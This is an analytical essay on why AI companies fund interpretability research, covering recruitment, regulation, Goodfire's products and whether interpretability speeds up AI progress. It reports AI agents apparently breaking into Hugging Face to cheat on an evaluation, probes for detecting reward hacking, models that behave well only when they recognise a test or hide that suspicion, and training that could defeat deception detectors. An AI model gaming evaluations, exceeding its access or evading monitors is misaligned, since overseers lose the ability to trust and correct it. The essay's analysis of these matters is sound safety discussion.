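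*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a 2024 review, sorts companies' papers by approach and considers why they do the work. It covers papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of the 80 papers, 31 dealt with improving human feedback in training and 19 (24%) with mechanistic interpretability. The review mostly excluded work on discrimination, so the 24% is not interpretability's share of everything these companies do about harm.

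The authors then considered how each kind of research affects a company's reputation, its regulatory position and the usefulness of its products. They judged that most customers wouldn't notice progress in interpretability, at least in the near future, so the effect on reputation was probably weak. Technical specialists would recognise impressive work, however, which would help with hiring. The authors reached these judgements by reasoning, without surveying customers or job applicants.

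They also offered a less commercial explanation. In their discussion of incentives, they say that Anthropic wrote 12 of 17 interpretability papers. Their results list 19, perhaps because they corrected an earlier version that had missed some. OpenAI and Google DeepMind sell similar products and recruit similar people, so both should have published more of this research if ordinary commercial incentives explained it. Either Anthropic's founders and staff cared about the subject for their own reasons, or a company known for safety has more to gain from it.

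### Reputation and recruitment

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the start-up Goodfire, published an essay arguing that neural networks are much easier to understand than most researchers believe. The essay made the general news, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes one of his examples, a neuron in an image model that fires for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had often cited this neuron as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks it detects pointed objects, since it also fires for cats' faces and pool tables but not for a snail's shell.

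In 2023, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% have one main meaning. The margin of error is about four percentage points, so the bigger concern is how generously he defined "one main meaning".

Several OpenAI employees were thrilled by the essay. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes one who thought the essay might be remembered as "a major moment in scientific history", and an observer who noticed that interpretability researchers were much calmer about it. Mowshowitz calls it good work that people had overhyped, and warns against comparing the old 1.7% directly with the roughly 90% that Cammarata estimates for a newer model. Neel Nanda told the Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could still be part of a dangerous plan when combined with other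 neurons.

This publicity was better than the 2024 review predicted, but it doesn't show that any customer chose a product because of it. The most enthusiastic readers worked in AI, which fits the review's claim that the benefit is in hiring. Goodfire also got the attention within days, long before anyone could have checked the results thoroughly.

Older evidence suggests that interpretability attracts recruits. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie reports that 14 of the 16 final projects at one AI safety training programme in June 2023 were on interpretability. One group's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many people as its other hackathons. Segerie thought this was a waste of talent. These figures measure interest in the topic, not acceptance of job offers, but a laboratory with a famous interpretability team is well placed to benefit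 from that interest.

The interpretability researchers a laboratory attracts and trains may leave for start-ups. Cammarata used to work at OpenAI, and Tom McGrath, chief scientist at the start-up Goodfire, led a research team at Google DeepMind.

### Influence over regulation

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* argues that regulation can give companies reasons both for and against pursuing interpretability. For example, a government might forbid driverless cars from considering pedestrians' demographics when planning for a crash. A manufacturer would find it hard to prove compliance without understanding its model's internals. If such a law is coming anyway, a company that is ahead in interpretability has an advantage over its rivals. But by showing that compliance is possible, the company might also make the law come sooner, and it may prefer no law at all.

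Investors and executives have since used interpretability to argue both for and against government restrictions. Andreessen Horowitz told British legislators that the black box problem was solved, which suited its opposition to regulation. Amodei stressed how much remained unsolved when he argued for controls on chip exports to China, which would also slow some of Anthropic's competitors. He later called for the government to be able to halt models, which is harder to explain by self-interest because the government could halt Anthropic's models too.

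It is less clear whether laboratories earn much credit with regulators for this research. Segerie pointed out in 2023 that none of the 50 safety practices for AI companies proposed in one paper mentioned interpretability. Regulators who mainly ask for behavioural tests give companies little reason to trace circuits.

### Goodfire and the sale of interpretability

The review left out one possible gain, income from selling tools for inspecting models, because the laboratories it covered sell the models themselves. Goodfire, which sells such tools, raised $7 million in its first funding round. At the time, it presented mechanistic interpretability as an answer to models that are hard to understand and debug, and cited a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders said they had suffered at least one bad consequence from unintended model behaviour.

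Goodfire raised another $50 million less than a year after its founding. Its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. In Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research*, Amodei says mechanistic interpretability is "among the best bets" for making networks understandable and steerable. Goodfire raised a further $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). The three rounds total $207 million.

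Goodfire's first main product, Ember, gave users direct access to a network's internal workings so they could adjust its behaviour. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes the company's current platform, Silico, as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an AI agent that plans and runs experiments on them. The company offers versions of Silico for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

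Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which announced its $150 million funding round, gives customers two reasons to buy from the company. The first is control, since a developer who can see which parts of a model cause a fault can correct them and watch for the fault when the model is in use. The second is scientific discovery. A network trained on biological data may have learned patterns that no biologist knows, and researchers might be able to extract them. Goodfire names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, as partners.

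Goodfire supports each reason with a result of its own. It says it used interpretability in training to halve a language model's hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. It also says it found a new class of biological markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying a model built by another partner, Prima Mente. It calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a large general-purpose model. If doctors can confirm and use the markers, patients will benefit as well as investors.

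Investment is evidence that investors expect sales, but not that customers are buying. The February announcement gives no revenue figures and describes Goodfire as working "deeply and selectively" with its partners, which suggests that it is as much a consulting business as a seller of a mass product. Still, the named partners are serious organisations that could have spent their time on something else, so their involvement is some evidence that they expect to benefit.

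Goodfire's customers are organisations that build or use models, so they decide which faults to look for. Goodfire says it helps medical partners reduce confounders, which are misleading patterns that accompany what a model is supposed to detect. For example, a model might recognise the scanner at a cancer hospital instead of the cancer. The hospital and its patients both want that mistake corrected. But Beth's hospital could buy the same service to make its spending forecasts more accurate, be satisfied with the results, and still pass her over.

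### Debugging and controlling products

In a 2023 review of the field, Segerie cited Stephen Casper's observation that nobody had publicly shown an interpretability technique being used in a leading commercial model. Even the image generator Stable Diffusion filtered out banned content crudely, by measuring how similar each picture was to a list of forbidden concepts and blocking any that scored above a threshold.

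Companies can now point to more gains from understanding their models. Ai2, the institute that develops the OLMo models, described in September 2026 how Goodfire had used Ai2's open training data and software to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples. Goodfire could then test targeted fixes without giving up the broader improvements from that stage of training. This gives developers a practical way to debug a model. If a model starts flattering users after training on 100,000 pairs of better and worse answers, the developer loses much less useful data by removing the few hundred pairs responsible than by discarding them all.

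The same month, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) announced probes for detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. The company presented the work as a response to a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to work out how to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire says its probes detect a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, efficiently enough to monitor models in real time.

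The claim about cost is plausible because a probe does very little computation compared with the model it reads. If a model has 30 billion parameters and a probe reads 5,000 activations for each word, the model performs roughly 30 billion multiplications per word and the probe adds 5,000. Having a second model of the same size read everything the first one wrote would roughly double the computation. On the podcast Latent Space, Goodfire staff similarly described probes that add almost no delay and safety filters that work word by word while the model is running.

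There is less evidence that companies gain from deeper understanding. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that attempts to use maps of a model's features for practical jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders were also disappointing. Probes are among those simpler methods, so a company could profit from them for years without reverse-engineering its model.

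### Whether insight speeds up AI development

For people who fear a catastrophe, the most worrying gain is faster progress. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* argues that understanding models better would help companies design more useful ones, because it is harder to improve a system nobody understands. The review cites a 2023 paper by Poli and others on an alternative to the attention mechanism in language models.

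In a related example, Segerie says that research on induction heads had already led to better architectures. An induction head is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If "Okafor" came after "Dr" earlier in a letter, the head makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Dr". Someone designing a cheaper architecture can therefore test small versions on copying tasks and abandon a design that fails before paying to train a large one.

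Another of his examples involves the logit lens, a technique for reading a model's intermediate layers as though each were the last. It shows which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Suppose that for 60% of words, the prediction is already settled halfway through. A company that stopped early for those words and used every layer for the rest would need

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7

of the usual computation, a saving of 30%. Segerie found a paper that sped up models with a very similar method. But it didn't cite the logit lens, so engineers may have had the idea without any help from interpretability research.

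He also gives a reason to expect companies to benefit sooner than the public. A company can measure speed or accuracy precisely and keep any change that improves either, but nobody has an equally clear measure of safety. A modest insight might therefore be enough to make a model faster but not safer.

The main reply is that such cases were rare. Segerie himself quotes Peter Barnett, who had seen only two papers in which interpretability improved language models, both from the same laboratory. Barnett thought most progress apart from scale came from people tinkering with architectures and keeping what worked. He expected that to change as models grew, because each failed experiment would cost more and researchers would look for insight to guide them.

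The count of two papers dates from 2023. Goodfire's hallucination result and its work with Ai2 are newer examples of interpretability in training. Both aimed to correct faults, though a model that invents fewer facts is also a better product. Neither shows that interpretability has sped up the race to build more powerful systems. Segerie complains both that the research has little practical use and that it dangerously accelerates AI, and these claims are in some tension. They could be true of different findings, but critics can't use the same unhelpful circuit diagram as evidence for both.

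### When a benefit becomes a fault

If Goodfire's probe detects a model cheating, Goodfire gets paid, the developer gets a better product and its customers get the work they asked for. To show that profit has distorted the research, critics need a case where a company's interests conflict with the public's and the company puts its own first.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that will earn $200 million a month. Its interpretability team finds signs that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and asks for three months to investigate, a delay that would cost $600 million. If the company hid the finding and someone exposed it, the scandal would cost $3 billion. Financially, hiding the finding would cost less on average if the chance of exposure were below 20%. Outside evaluators make exposure more likely if they can see such findings and publish without the company's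 permission, which is a good argument for terms like those METR has at Anthropic.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* lists reasons why companies leave safety research unpublished, including competition, national security and the effort of writing a paper, but it doesn't identify a case like this one. The suspicion is reasonable, but the general warning about selective publication from Sharkey and colleagues doesn't establish that any laboratory has done it either. There is also some evidence of candour. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview often suspected it was being tested but didn't say so, which made the company's own safety tests look weaker. A finding that forced a laboratory to postpone a release would be a harder test of its honesty.

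Outsiders would also struggle to tell from the published record why a laboratory had withheld an interpretability finding. Segerie quotes Nate Soares, a safety researcher who encourages his colleagues to keep such findings private if they could significantly advance AI's capabilities. A laboratory that did so might be protecting the public, its lead over competitors, or both.

A company can also avoid awkward findings by not looking for them. The 2024 review describes this problem in research that deliberately builds misaligned models to study them. If a company can be shown to have known how its product might be unsafe, a court is more likely to find it negligent when something goes wrong. The same reasoning could apply to research on circuits. An employer's lawyers might prefer that nobody search a hiring model for a stand-in for gender, because a rejected applicant could demand the results.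 Legal risk doesn't always stop companies from doing such research, however. The review predicted that companies would find research on deliberately misaligned models unattractive, but that Anthropic might continue it. Anthropic has since planted flaws in a model for its own teams to find.

Using interpretability in training creates a conflict even without secrecy. Goodfire uses what it finds inside a model to shape what the model learns, which Amodei advises developers not to do. This may be harmless when the goal is to reduce hallucinations, especially if developers take their readings from a separate copy of the model that training doesn't change. But training against deception could make deception detectors unreliable, and the public needs those most. A developer could guard against this by reserving some detectors for checks after training, but a customer paying for fewer errors this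 quarter has little reason to ask for that.
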